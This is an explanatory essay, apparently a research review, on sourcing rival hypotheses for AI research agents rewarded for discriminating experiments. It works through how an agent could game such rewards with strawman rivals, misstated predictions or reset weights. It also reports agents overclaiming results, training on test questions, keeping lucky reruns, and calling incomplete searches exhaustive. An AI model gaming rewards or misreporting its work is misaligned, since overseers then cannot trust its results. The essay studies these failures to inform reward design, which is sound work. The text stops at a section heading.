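# Where rival hypotheses should come from when an AI research agent is rewarded for telling them apart: published sets or the agent's own

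## What does it mean to reward an experiment for telling rival hypotheses apart?

A research agent is an AI system that does some or all of a scientist's work, which includes proposing hypotheses, choosing experiments and interpreting results. Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the agent's behaviour and adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behaviour more common. One option is to score the agent with a discrimination reward, which gives it credit for choosing discriminating experiments. The likely results of a discriminating experiment differ depending on which hypothesis is true. For example, if a patient's fever could come from a virus or from bacteria, the agent would earn credit for choosing a bacterial culture, which may show which is the cause, rather than another temperature reading, which would reveal almost nothing about it.

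The hypothesis under test is the explanation that the agent currently puts forward, and a rival is any other explanation of the same facts. The same experiment can earn a large reward against one rival and almost nothing against another, so it matters where the rivals come from. The designer can take them from papers or a panel of experts and freeze the list before scoring begins (a fixed bank), or the agent that earns the reward can write them itself.

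### Why scientists want rivals

The case for considering rival hypotheses is much older than AI. In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), the geologist T. C. Chamberlin warned that an investigator with only one explanation grows fond of it, dwells on the facts that support it, neglects the others, and ends up forcing the facts to fit. He called this fondness "parental affection". His remedy was to consider every reasonable explanation from the outset, so that the investigator is the parent of them all and favours none. The investigator did not have to invent them all, since the relation could be one of "adoption, if not of authorship". Chamberlin therefore allowed both hypotheses taken from others and the investigator's own, and he did not rank the two sources.

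In *Strong Inference* (1964), the biophysicist John Platt turned the attitude into a procedure. The investigator devises alternative hypotheses, devises an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, runs it cleanly, and repeats the process with whatever survives. Platt regarded the first two steps as acts of invention and left how to perform them to other works. He reported that the physicist Leo Szilard had told a 1958 conference there were only about five ways cells could be making proteins, not fifty, and that a few experiments would separate them. The speed of strong inference depends on this kind of confidence that the list of hypotheses is short and complete. If the right answer is a sixth way, the procedure will quickly leave the investigator with no hypothesis, or with the best of the wrong ones.

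AI adds another reason to reward such experiments, because agents can produce plausible explanations with little effort. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) contrasts data analysis with software. A coding agent runs each program against tests, and every failure removes a wrong program. An agent analysing a fixed dataset has no such check. It can change the sample, the control variables or the statistical model any number of times, and each change tends to add a plausible explanation instead of removing one. Fa and Culjak argue that only new measurements, from experiments designed so that competing explanations predict different results, narrow the set of explanations.

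To illustrate, they gave two agents the same US health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D are less depressed and the other to find no relationship, and they restricted both to defensible choices. The first agent reported that depression scores fell by 0.045 points for every 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (95% interval 0.023 to 0.068). The second reported no association, but its result does not quite rule out the first. In the same units, its estimate is a rise of 0.005 points, with an interval from −0.050 to +0.060 that only just includes a fall of 0.045. Still, telling each agent which conclusion to reach was enough to produce a respectable analysis that reached it.

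Fa and Culjak want every agent-assisted claim to come with a serious attempt to refute it. Because refutations are now as easy to produce as analyses, they would have the same agent propose the alternative explanations. Their position paper includes one toy demonstration and does not discuss rewards. An agent rewarded for the attempt has a reason to choose explanations that are easy to rule out (strawman rivals).

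### Putting a number on discrimination

The usual reward for an experiment is its expected information gain, the average number of bits by which it reduces uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to train language models and credits the idea to the statistician Dennis Lindley (1956).

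The calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes/no result with probability $p$ of "yes", the entropy is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 0 when the result is certain and 1 bit when it is a coin toss. Suppose hypothesis $i$ has weight $w_i$ (the current probability that it is true) and predicts "yes" with probability $p_i$. Then

$$\text{expected gain} = H\Big(\sum_i w_i p_i\Big) - \sum_i w_i H(p_i).$$

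The gain is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. The first term measures how uncertain the result is when one doesn't know which hypothesis holds, and the second measures how uncertain it would remain after one learned that. The difference is the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between the hypotheses. If every hypothesis gives an experiment's two possible outcomes equal probability, the result is very uncertain, but the gain is zero because the hypotheses agree.

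Suppose an agent holds hypothesis A, and L is a rival from the published literature. Each has weight one half, and two experiments are available.

| | A predicts "yes" | L predicts "yes" | Averaged prediction | Its entropy | Average of the two entropies | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.875 | 0.5436 | 0.5394 | 0.004 bits |
| Experiment 2 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.9928 | 0.9261 | 0.067 bits |

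Experiment 2 is the better choice because its information gain is about sixteen times as large. An agent rewarded for successful predictions would choose experiment 1, where A's prediction of "yes" comes true 90% of the time if A is right. That success would be weak evidence for A, because the prediction also comes true 85% of the time if A is wrong. Neither experiment is close to Platt's ideal. If A predicted "yes" and L predicted "no", both with certainty, a single run would gain a full bit and show which hypothesis is right.

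The expected gain depends on the hypotheses' weights as well as their predictions. If A already has a probability of 0.9, the expected gain from experiment 2 drops from 0.067 to 0.025 bits, because there is less left to learn. The formula also assumes that exactly one hypothesis on the list is true, which fails in Chamberlin's favourite case. He thought that old river valleys, glacial digging and a sagging crust had all helped to form the basins of the Great Lakes. A designer can fix this by adding the combination to the list, but only if someone has thought of it.

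Statisticians have other criteria. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, cites Box and Hill's 1967 work on telling mechanistic models apart alongside Lindley's. Under T-optimality, which Atkinson and Fedorov introduced in 1975, the best design is the one that would best expose a wrong model, assuming a particular other model is true. Harman and Müller (2018), in *A design criterion for symmetric model discrimination based on nominal confidence sets*, object that this assumes what the experiment is meant to find out.

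### Credit for the prospect or for the result

Anyone with the predictions and weights can compute the expected gain before the experiment runs. The alternative is to wait for the result and reward what it showed. In experiment 2, a "yes" raises the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.64 and reduces the uncertainty by 0.054 bits. A "no" lowers the probability of A to 0.33 and reduces the uncertainty by 0.082 bits. The average of these two reductions, weighted by how often each answer should occur, is the same 0.067 bits as the expected gain.

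The two kinds of credit can differ sharply on a single run. If A starts at 0.9 and experiment 2 comes out "no", the probability of A falls to 0.82 and uncertainty *rises* by 0.215 bits. An agent rewarded for reducing uncertainty would therefore lose credit for finding evidence against the hypothesis it favours. Rewarding the size of the change in belief, in either direction, avoids this. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) notes that expected gain is never negative for a reasoner who updates consistently by Bayes' rule, but that language models are not perfect Bayesian reasoners, and the gains they realize in training can depart from the theory.

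Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, compared the two rewards using Twenty Questions, where each question is an experiment and each possible answer to the game is a hypothesis. Models trained on expected gain identified 43.3% of hidden animals, against 34.0% for models trained on realized gain. Expected gain also did better on plants and countries, but worse on celebrities (17.3% against 23.3%). The researchers think lower noise explains much of the advantage. Their realized reward also depended on the program knowing the hidden animal, so that it could reward results that pointed towards it, whereas working scientists have no such answer key.

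The advantage of expected credit is that a research agent earns nothing extra from a lucky or misreported result. Its weakness is that the credit doesn't depend on the actual result at all. If somebody wrote 0.4 as L's prediction where a competent defender of L would have written 0.65, the agent still receives its 0.067 bits. Realized credit does depend on the actual result, but the same written predictions still determine how that result is scored.

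### Who does which job

Before anyone can compute the figure for experiment 2, someone has to name L as a rival, write down the 0.4, set the weights at one half each, and think of experiment 2. After the experiment, someone has to judge whether the result was a "yes" and how far it should move the weights. A designer can give each of these jobs to the agent or withhold it, so a setup can be partly "fixed" and partly "agent-written".

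Hartmann and colleagues also train a model on Twenty Questions. The model lists candidate answers that fit the game so far, estimates the chance of a "yes" to its next question under each candidate, and asks the question. A separate frozen model replies. The model under training therefore writes both the rival hypotheses and the predictions that determine its own information reward. A second reward, for guessing the target, ties the training to the truth, but open research questions seldom offer such a reward.

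Kriz and colleagues are near the other end. They use a fixed list of 200 animals and have an outside model, GPT-5, write the predictions. Murphy's system falls in between. It looks for equations that describe, for instance, how fast an enzyme reaction runs. In the chemistry tests, it began with nine textbook mechanisms and up to twelve proposals from a language model, and it requested more when the existing equations fitted badly. Conventional numerical software did everything else. The system uses information gain to pick the next experiment, not to train the language model, so the model isn't rewarded for the rivals it proposes.

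| Job | Hartmann and colleagues | Murphy (chemistry tests) | Kriz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the rivals | Model under training | Textbook mechanisms plus a language model | Fixed list of 200 animals |
| Write their predictions | Model under training | Numerical fitting of each equation | GPT-5 |
| Weight them | Equal, after dropping candidates that clash with earlier answers | By fit to the data, with a penalty for complexity | Equal at first, then Bayes' rule |
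| Choose the experiment | Model under training | Optimization software | Model under training |
| Judge the result | Frozen model answers yes or no | Software refits and reweights | GPT-5 answers, Bayes' rule updates |

None of these systems requires the rewarded model to judge messy evidence, which seems wise. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed models up to sixteen published biological results at a time and asked how probable a related hypothesis was. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked supported hypotheses above unsupported ones more often than not, but their stated probabilities scored no better than answering 50% every time. The models also changed their beliefs more than the outcomes justified. In the example, a "yes" in experiment 2 is 1.75 times as likely under A as under L, which should take A from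 0.50 to 0.64; an agent that overreacts might go to 0.75. These errors affect which experiments a model chooses. An open model that the team trained to give honest probabilities chose experiments that each yielded about 2.5 times as much information as those chosen by the best frontier model tested.

No study appears to have changed only the source of the rivals while keeping the agent and the other jobs the same. Kriz and colleagues come closest. They trained a version of Hartmann's method without the extra reward for guessing alongside their own method, and theirs did better on animals, plants and countries and about equally well on celebrities. But their model also learned to reason before each question, and the other did not. The comparison is fairer without that reasoning. Training against the fixed list and GPT-5's predictions still improved play on animals, while training on self-generated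 candidates did not improve on the untrained model. Even then, both the source of the rivals and the source of the predictions differed, so the result favours outside supply in general but doesn't show which part of it helped.

### Banks that list only the rivals, and closed banks

The agent can propose its own hypothesis and take only the rivals from a fixed bank. If the agent proposes A and the bank supplies L, the reward depends on how well the experiment separates the two. This leaves the agent free to propose something nobody has thought of. But a new hypothesis has no published predictions, so someone must supply the 0.7 for A. The obvious choice is the agent, which then still controls half of the comparison.

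In a closed bank, the hypothesis under test must also be on the list. Kriz and colleagues trained this way, with the hidden animal always one of the 200. The designer then controls the 0.7 as well as the 0.4, but an agent with an unlisted idea can't earn any reward by testing it. The habits of questioning it learns may still carry over to unlisted hypotheses. After Kriz and colleagues trained their model on closed lists of diseases, it gathered evidence that led to the right diagnosis in 94.7% of skin cases whose diagnoses were not on the lists, up from 90.5%. With 95 cases, a difference of that size could be partly chance.

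### What a designer has to weigh

A source of rival hypotheses can fail by being easy to game, by missing good explanations, or by letting the agent learn too much about the list used to score it.

Gaming the reward means raising it without running better experiments. The more jobs in the table an agent does, the more ways it has to game the reward, and a designer who doesn't let it name the rival hypotheses removes only one of those ways.

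Coverage is the share of plausible explanations that a set of rivals contains. Kriz and colleagues show how much it can matter in a guessing game about animals. They trained one model against a list of 100 assorted animals and another against a list of 100 mammals, then tested both on animals in general. "Is it a mammal?" is one of the best opening questions in the game, but its expected gain against a list of mammals is about zero, so the second model got no credit for asking it. That model identified 16.7% of the animals, while the first identified 41.3%. A bank of rivals drawn from a literature that omits a whole class of explanations would distort an agent's choices in the same way, as would rivals generated by an agent that fails to think of that class.

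Leakage is any way the agent can learn what is in the bank used to score it. An agent that knows L is the only rival can look for experiments whose results L would predict badly, whether or not they test explanations outside the bank. Leakage doesn't apply to rivals the agent writes itself, because it knows the whole list from the start and can rewrite it.

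## How can an agent raise its reward by writing weak rivals?

An agent that writes its own rivals can raise its reward by adding one that earlier data have all but ruled out. Suppose the agent testing A adds such a rival, S, which predicts "yes" with probability 0.10 in experiment 1 and 0.60 in experiment 2. If A and S are the only hypotheses on the list, each with weight one half, the expected gain is 0.531 bits from experiment 1 and 0.008 bits from experiment 2. Against L, the serious rival, the gains were 0.004 and 0.067 bits. Replacing L with S therefore makes the best available reward about eight times as large, and the agent earns it by running experiment 1, which reveals almost nothing about whether A or L is right.

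Rewarding the agent only after the result is known doesn't solve the problem. A "yes" in experiment 1 raises the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.90, and a "no" lowers it to 0.10. Either result reduces the uncertainty by 0.531 bits. The likely answer is "yes", since A and L both predict it, so the agent will usually end up with what looks like strong support for A. With L as the rival, the same "yes" would raise the probability of A only from 0.50 to 0.51.

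Keeping L on the list alongside S doesn't help much either, as the third row of this table shows.

| A's opponents | Gain from experiment 1 (bits) | Gain from experiment 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0.004 | 0.067 |
| S | 0.531 | 0.008 |
| L and S, with equal weights for all three hypotheses | 0.444 | 0.046 |
| L and S, with a weight of 3% for S | 0.068 | 0.065 |
| L, with its prediction for experiment 1 misstated as 0.10 | 0.531 | 0.067 |
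| "No effect", predicting 0.50 in both experiments | 0.147 | 0.030 |

Only the first row clearly favours experiment 2. The numbers are invented, so these calculations show that the reward can favour the wrong experiment, but not how often a real agent would write such lists.

### Weights, predictions and missing rivals

S does damage only because its weight is too high. If S had a 0.1% chance of being true, and A and L split the rest equally, experiment 1 would gain 0.006 bits and experiment 2 would gain 0.067, so the agent would still choose the useful experiment. At a weight of 3%, it would choose experiment 1. Hartmann and colleagues' equal weighting would give S the same weight as A and L unless earlier results had ruled it out completely. That is reasonable in Twenty Questions, where a single "no" can rule out half the animals, but in research an agent can usually patch an implausible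 explanation until it fits the data. The agent could also list S three times in different words, raising its share under equal weighting from a third to three fifths.

The agent can get the same result with a respectable rival by giving it foolish predictions. If it lists L but writes 0.10 instead of 0.85 as L's prediction for experiment 1, the gain is again 0.531 bits, and a reviewer who checks only the names of the rivals will find nothing wrong. Smaller distortions also raise the gain. In experiment 2, lowering L's prediction from 0.40 to 0.20 raises it from 0.067 to 0.191 bits. A reviewer would struggle to prove that 0.20 is wrong, because papers seldom state such probabilities.

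An agent gains more reward from inflating weights as a campaign goes on. After a "yes" in experiment 1, the probability of S should fall from one half to 0.10, and the expected gain from repeating the experiment is then only 0.211 bits. After a second "yes" it is 0.030 bits. An agent that resets S to one half each time can collect 0.531 bits for every repeat. Two equally weighted hypotheses leave 1 bit to learn, so with honest updating the expected gains over a whole campaign add up to at most 1 bit on average, but resetting the weights removes this limit.

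Finally, the agent can leave out the closest rival. Dropping L from the list of three raises the gain from experiment 1 from 0.444 to 0.531 bits. The omission raises the reward far more if the designer adds a bonus for campaigns that end with a single surviving hypothesis, because S is easy to eliminate and L is not. An honest agent that failed to think of L would get the same score.

### Testing only against "no effect"

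Much of science already uses a standard rival, the null hypothesis that there is no effect. In the example, a null that predicts "yes" half the time makes experiment 1 worth about five times as much as experiment 2. Rejecting the null is useful when nobody knows whether there is anything to explain, but it does little to support A over L, since both predict an effect.

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system that works this way. POPPER doesn't use a discrimination reward, but it shows how much a careful designer can guarantee when the null hypothesis is the only rival.

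One language-model agent receives a hypothesis, such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of Interleukin-2" (an immune signalling protein), along with the names of the columns in some large datasets. It proposes something measurable that should hold if the hypothesis is true, and a matching null hypothesis. A separate model discards tests that seem irrelevant. A further agent then analyses the data and reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. POPPER converts each p-value $p$ into an e-value,

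$$e = \kappa\, p^{\kappa-1}, \qquad 0<\kappa<1,$$

which is large when $p$ is small and averages no more than 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It multiplies the e-values together and declares the hypothesis validated once the product reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the error rate the user will accept. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the threshold is 10.

In the ZAP70 run, the first test gave a p-value of 1.0, which left the product at 0.5. In the second, ZAP70's activity correlated with that of interleukin-2 genes across tissues (p = 0.0088), and the product rose to 2.67. The third test failed to produce a p-value. In the fourth, rare ZAP70 variants were associated with immune traits (p = 0.00047), and the product rose to 30.78.

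Huang and colleagues prove that if the main null hypothesis is true, the chance of a false validation is at most $\alpha$, even though the agent chooses each test after seeing the earlier results and decides when to stop. Without this guarantee, an agent could keep testing until something came out significant. The proof assumes that each e-value is valid given what the agent has already seen, that the decision to stop depends only on data already used, and that the main null hypothesis implies every small null hypothesis. For example, if ZAP70 does not regulate interleukin-2, then every "no correlation" or "no difference" hypothesis that the agent tests must also be true.

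A missing rival can violate that last condition. Immune cells called T cells make most of the body's interleukin-2, and they also rely on ZAP70. Tissues rich in T cells would therefore show both, even if ZAP70 had no influence on interleukin-2. In that case, the main null hypothesis would be true, the "no correlation" hypothesis would be false, and the guarantee would not apply. The error control doesn't protect against explanations nobody has considered, because it assumes that they don't exist.

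POPPER's defence against such tests is the relevance check. On hypotheses about interleukin-2, POPPER falsely validated 8.2% with the check and 34.0% without it. On another immune protein, the figures were 8.5% and 30.0%. The check was more lenient than human raters, rating 85% of a sample of proposed tests as strongly implied by the hypothesis, while the humans passed 77%. The error rate also depends on the model. With the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5, the same procedure falsely validated 78% of the interleukin-2 hypotheses.

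The good figures cover only part of the problem. The team created hypotheses that were certainly false by shuffling the columns of each dataset, which destroys correlations that come from a shared cause as well as those that come from a direct effect. The 8.2% is therefore the error rate when no variables are related, and the T-cell explanation could not arise under those conditions.

### Why no intent is needed

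This can happen without the agent planning it. Suppose a model drafts eight lists of rivals for the same question and one happens to include S. That list earns 0.444 bits or more, while the others earn 0.067. Reinforcement learning then makes lists like the high-scoring one more common. The same thing happens without training if a program generates many lists and keeps the one with the highest score.

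Simulations show how strong the incentive to write weak rivals can be. *Design of Experiments for Model Discrimination Hybridising Analytical and Data-Driven Approaches* (Olofsson, Deisenroth and Misener, 2018) compared four mathematical models of a biochemical network. The researchers generated data from the first model, gave their program 20 measurements, and let it choose up to 100 more experiments to find out which model was right. They tried three standard ways of selecting experiments and discarding models. Most runs were inconclusive because the first two models' predictions usually differed by less than the measurement noise. To confirm this explanation, the researchers removed the second model and ran the study again.

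| How the program discards models | Success with four models | Success with three | Inconclusive with four | Inconclusive with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each model | 15.9% | 89.5% | 76.2% | 4.4% |
| Test of fit (chi-squared) | 9.5% | 77.2% | 90.5% | 21.9% |
| Fit with a penalty for complexity (Akaike weights) | 33.3% | 95.6% | 58.7% | 2.6% |

The procedure had mostly failed, but it mostly succeeded after one line was deleted from the list, with the network, instruments and software unchanged. The successful campaigns also needed fewer experiments.

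The deletion was harmless here because the researchers knew that the second model was false, which a working scientist wouldn't know. If the second model had produced the data, removing it would probably have led the program to choose the first model with confidence, since the two make nearly the same predictions. Two of the three methods choose whichever listed model is least inaccurate. The test of fit can reject every model, but a model very similar to the true one would usually pass it. Olofsson and colleagues recommend that scientists with indistinguishable models reduce the noise or measure something new, both of which cost money, unlike deleting a rival.

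*GPdoemd*, a longer companion paper by Olofsson, Hebing and colleagues (2018), includes a case where the list of rivals stayed the same and only the true model changed. The list had five models of a reaction in a mixed fluid. When the third model generated the data, every campaign using the standard formulas succeeded, after an average of one to five extra experiments. When the fifth model generated the data, success rates ranged from 34% to 98% depending on the method, even with the limit raised from 20 experiments to 100. The fifth model, unlike the third, closely resembles another on the list. An agent rewarded for reaching conclusions would therefore benefit from avoiding lists with closely similar models, though those are often the lists most worth testing.

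### People who choose their own opponents

Researchers with a stake in the result face a similar temptation. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) reviewed drug-company-funded trials that compared newer antipsychotics with each other, to see whether the winning drug depended on the sponsor. The title describes a loop that fair comparisons of the same drugs on the same measure should not produce.

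Pooling the trials breaks the loop. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics*, which covers 78 studies and 13,558 participants, found that olanzapine reduced symptoms more than risperidone or quetiapine did, and that risperidone did better than quetiapine. The pooled results therefore contradict only "quetiapine beats olanzapine", at least on symptoms. Whoever designs a trial can influence the result without falsifying anything, for example by giving the competing drug at too low a dose. This is much like listing L with a foolish prediction, because the rival is named correctly but tested in a weakened form.

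*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed 82 papers that aimed to solve the equations of fluid flow faster with machine learning than with standard numerical software. Of these, 76 claimed to outperform the standard method, but 60 of those 76 (79%) had used a weak version of it for the comparison.

The comparisons were weak in two ways, and an agent's rivals can be weak in similar ways. Some papers chose a slow numerical method when much faster ones existed, which is like choosing S over L. Others chose a good method but ran it at far higher accuracy than the machine-learning system achieved. Numerical software can trade accuracy for speed, so a fair comparison would have let it run at lower resolution. Otherwise, a program run at low resolution could count as many times faster than the same program run at high resolution.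 Handicapping a good method in this way is like listing L but misstating what it predicts.

McGreivy and Hakim then reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. In nine, the new baseline was at least a hundred times faster than the original, and in seven it beat the machine-learning system. They picked mostly well-known papers on simpler equations, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for the whole field. Papers with fair comparisons also tended to report smaller improvements, much as an agent earns less reward when the rival hypothesis is a serious one.

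The review blames weak baselines on the many choices open to researchers and the preference for positive results, and doesn't accuse anyone of fraud. It also notes that finding the best numerical method for an equation takes expertise. Three of the papers reported a stronger baseline in the body or appendix but used the weaker one in the abstract. The review covers one field up to about 2023, so it may not describe machine learning today. But it shows that competent people, publishing under their own names and subject to peer review, chose weak baselines most of the time.

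### What research agents do

No published study appears to have shown a research agent writing weak rivals to raise its reward for telling hypotheses apart. Weak rivals could explain why training on self-generated candidates didn't help in Kriz and colleagues' animal game, but so could incomplete lists of candidates or poor probability estimates. The other evidence is indirect because it concerns agents that supply a different part of their own score.

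*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that scores hypotheses by the change in a language model's own belief. The system has no list of rivals. The model looks at a dataset, proposes a hypothesis, and answers several times whether it is true. Other copies of the model then write and run an analysis, and the model answers again after seeing the results. The program uses the answers to estimate the probability that the hypothesis is true before and after the analysis, and counts a surprise if that probability crosses one half. Suppose 8 of 10 answers are "true" beforehand and 1 of 10 afterwards. The formula starts with one imaginary "true" and one imaginary "false", so the initial probability is 9/12, or 0.75. Adding the later answers gives 10/22, or 0.45, which counts as a surprise. The program looks for more hypotheses near those that produced surprises,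 while still trying new areas.

The model thus supplies the hypothesis, the initial belief, the experiment and the final belief. Even so, human judges with scientific training agreed that 67% of the results rewarded as surprising were surprising. When the search instead relied on asking the model outright whether a result was surprising, interesting or useful, that figure was between 11% and 21%. The way a designer elicits the model's beliefs evidently has a large effect on how often people agree that a result is surprising.

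The follow-up, *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026), found a flaw that matches the inflated weights described above. AutoDiscovery asked for the model's initial belief as if there had been no earlier experiments, so a finding could count as a surprise even when previous findings already implied it. Showing the model up to 25 related earlier findings before asking what it believed removed 53.5% of the surprises and created new ones equal to 16% of the original number, a net fall of 37.5%. Human experts gave somewhat lower figures, judging that earlier findings would have been informative for 13 of 44 surprises in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science. Nobody had trained the model to exploit the stale beliefs, but the search still returned to areas where the score was high.

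When the reward was corrected to use updated beliefs and nothing else changed, the system found about as many genuine surprises as before. It found 30.6% more only after the researchers also changed how it selected hypotheses, by removing duplicates, skipping ideas that earlier findings already bore on, and favouring unfamiliar ones. The same language model's beliefs defined a "genuine" surprise throughout, so the improvement depends on that model's judgement. For an agent that writes rivals, the result suggests that honest weights may be necessary but not enough if the agent keeps proposing the same kind of rival.

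*Unlocking the next era of therapeutic discovery* describes how the biotechnology company Owkin trained a small language model to propose cancer treatments. A panel of AI judges scored each proposal on novelty, scientific rationale and three practical criteria. In early experiments, the model proposed a drug aimed at TREG3R, a gene that does not exist. The proposal gave a plausible account of the biology and scored high on novelty. In another early run, the model began to propose the same target, CXCR4, for every type of cancer.

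Both failures concern hypotheses, so they are only analogies for what might happen with rivals. An invented rival would be easy to refute and might look impressively original, and an agent that found one strawman that earned a high reward might use it for every question. Owkin now looks up each gene in a reference table and gives a reward of zero if it isn't there. It dealt with the repetition by penalising the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. A gene table is a simple test for screening rivals, but it would pass one that gives a real gene an absurd role.

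Agents are also poor judges of their own results. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of 119 research runs. In two of the benchmarks, the logs recorded how well each experiment had really done. When agents tried to train a small language model faster, only 16% of the improvements they claimed were real, and when they designed computer chips, 29% were. In the training task, 60% of follow-up experiments built on an improvement that had not happened. Running the same configuration twice changed the score by more than most of the agents' modifications did, so the agents had overlooked chance as an explanation. These agents weren't writing lists of rivals, and their mistakes may have been honest, but an agent that overlooks chance when reading its own results is a doubtful choice for deciding which explanations to test.

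In the same logs, cheating seems to depend heavily on opportunity. Shi and colleagues looked for rule-breaking in runs where agents had to improve a small language model's score on a benchmark. When the benchmark tested the use of software functions, they flagged 10 of 14 runs, and the benchmark's own auditors found cheating in 8. When it tested competition mathematics, neither group found any in 15 runs. Where they could cheat, some agents wrote training examples based on the test questions, while others reran the same recipe and kept the luckiest score.

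## How good are the rivals that an agent writes when it is not gaming the reward?

An agent can write poor rivals even when it has no incentive to, because it may think of only a few of the plausible explanations, or name the right ones and misjudge what they predict. Several research groups have tested models that gained nothing from making rivals easy to beat, so the mistakes they found are better evidence of limited ability than of gaming.

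### How many of the possible explanations a model finds

In real research nobody has the full list of plausible explanations, so nobody can measure how much of it an agent covers. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using puzzles small enough for a program to list every explanation that fits the observations. The first puzzle is to work out which parts of a network influence which others. Suppose disturbing A changes B and C, disturbing B changes only C, and disturbing C changes nothing. A chain of influence from A to B to C explains this, but so does the same chain with a direct link from A to C added. The second puzzle is to find stacks of blocks that match a view from above. The third is to find logical formulas that relate a trait in two parents to a trait in their offspring.

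The model usually makes as many proposals as there are explanations on the full list. Validity is the share of proposals that fit the observations, uniqueness is the share that don't repeat an earlier proposal, and recovery is the share of the full list that the model finds. Suppose ten explanations exist and a model makes ten proposals. Eight fit the observations, but three of those are repeats, and the other two are wrong and differ from each other. Validity is 80%, uniqueness 70% and recovery 50%. Recovery is coverage measured against a list known to be complete.

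On small puzzles the best models found nearly everything. On larger ones they didn't:

| | Recovery, 160 causal networks | Recovery, 125 block arrangements | Recovery, hardest logic puzzles | Validity, hardest logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.2% | 48.0% | 65.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 64.8% | 47.4% | 52.2% |
| Grok-4 | 57.7% | 79.2% | 36.5% | 40.6% |

In the network and block puzzles, every proposal from these three models was valid, but the models missed between 21% and 42% of the possible explanations. Checking the proposals one at a time would not have revealed these omissions.

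The models also tended to find simple explanations and miss complex ones. In the hardest logic puzzles, GPT-5 found 68% of the formulas with up to three logical operators, but neither it nor any other model found any with four or five. On a puzzle with 40 valid formulas, GPT-4o stopped after finding 9 and described its search as exhaustive. Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped at 22 and 23, on the grounds that they had enough. So an agent's claim that its list of rivals is complete is weak evidence that no rivals are missing.

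Some missed explanations would not affect a discrimination reward. The logic puzzles in *HypoSpace* have two yes/no inputs, which allow only sixteen different patterns of output, but the benchmark counts many formulas as different even when they always give the same output. For example, it lists "both parents have the trait" and "it is not the case that either parent lacks it" separately, though no experiment on those inputs could tell them apart. An agent that proposed one would lose no reward by omitting the other. The zero for complex formulas is therefore less worrying than it looks.

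An experimenter could, however, distinguish the plain chain network from the one with an extra link by holding B fixed and changing A. If C still changes, there is a direct link from A to C. An agent that listed only the plain chain would get no reward for running that experiment.

### Why more draws do not find the rest

The obvious remedy is to ask for more proposals. Chen and colleagues explain why this can fail when a model strongly prefers a few answers. If a model produces explanation $h$ with probability $p(h)$ each time, the chance of seeing it at least once in $N$ independent draws is

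$$1-(1-p(h))^N.$$

If a model has a small chance $p(h)$ of giving explanation $h$ in each draw, the chance that $h$ appears at least once in $N$ draws is roughly $N \times p(h)$, so an explanation that is half as likely needs about twice as many draws. Suppose 100 explanations are valid, but ten of them make up 95% of the model's answers and the other ninety share the remaining 5% equally. In 100 draws, the model would find about 15 of the 100 on average. A given rare explanation would need about 1,250 draws for an even chance of appearing, and finding 90 of the 100 would take about 4,000, even if every draw were valid. If the model never produces some explanation at all, no number of draws will help.

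This argument assumes that each draw is independent of the earlier ones, but the puzzles' definitions give the model access to its previous proposals. Drawing uniformly at random 160 times from 160 networks, with repeats allowed, would find only 63% of them on average. GPT-5's 71% is better than that, and is a poor result only because a model with access to its previous proposals could avoid repeating them.

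In experiments on the hardest logic puzzles, tripling the number of proposals produced no large gain, which supports the pessimism about drawing more of them. Recovery rose by 1.8 points for Claude Opus 4 but fell by 1.4 for GPT-4o and 9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An extra proposal can't remove a hypothesis already found, so the falls presumably reflect variation between runs.

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often, didn't reliably help either. GPT-4o recovered 8.6% at a low temperature, 14.0% at a medium one and 10.5% at a high one. A higher temperature makes each word choice more random, but an unusual explanation requires a series of unusual choices that fit together. Random changes are more likely to produce an error or a variant of an explanation the model already favours.

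Asking directly for explanations at each level of complexity improved overall recovery for four of the seven models. Grok-4 went from recovering none of the complex formulas to recovering 17.2% of them. But overall recovery fell by 7.7 points for GPT-5 and 19.2 points for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers also divided the requests according to how many valid formulas existed at each level, which a designer wouldn't know in real research.

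None of these models is newer than August 2025. A more recent test, *Searching for What Matters* (2026), is closer to ordinary data analysis. An agent gets a table with at least a million rows and has to find what affects an outcome, such as whether customers leave. The researchers generated the data from a hidden simulation containing 351 effects across 15 tables, so they could check any claim by intervening in the simulation. The best agent found about half the effects, and 47% of its distinct proposals were correct.

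Most of the failures came after an agent had noticed a relevant variable. One example is the hypothesis that a gap of more than 47 days since the last purchase raises any customer's chance of leaving by six percentage points. An agent that proposes "customers who haven't bought anything lately tend to leave" has the right idea but omits the threshold, whom it applies to and the size of the effect. Without those details, nobody can calculate what the hypothesis predicts.

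### Working out what a rival predicts

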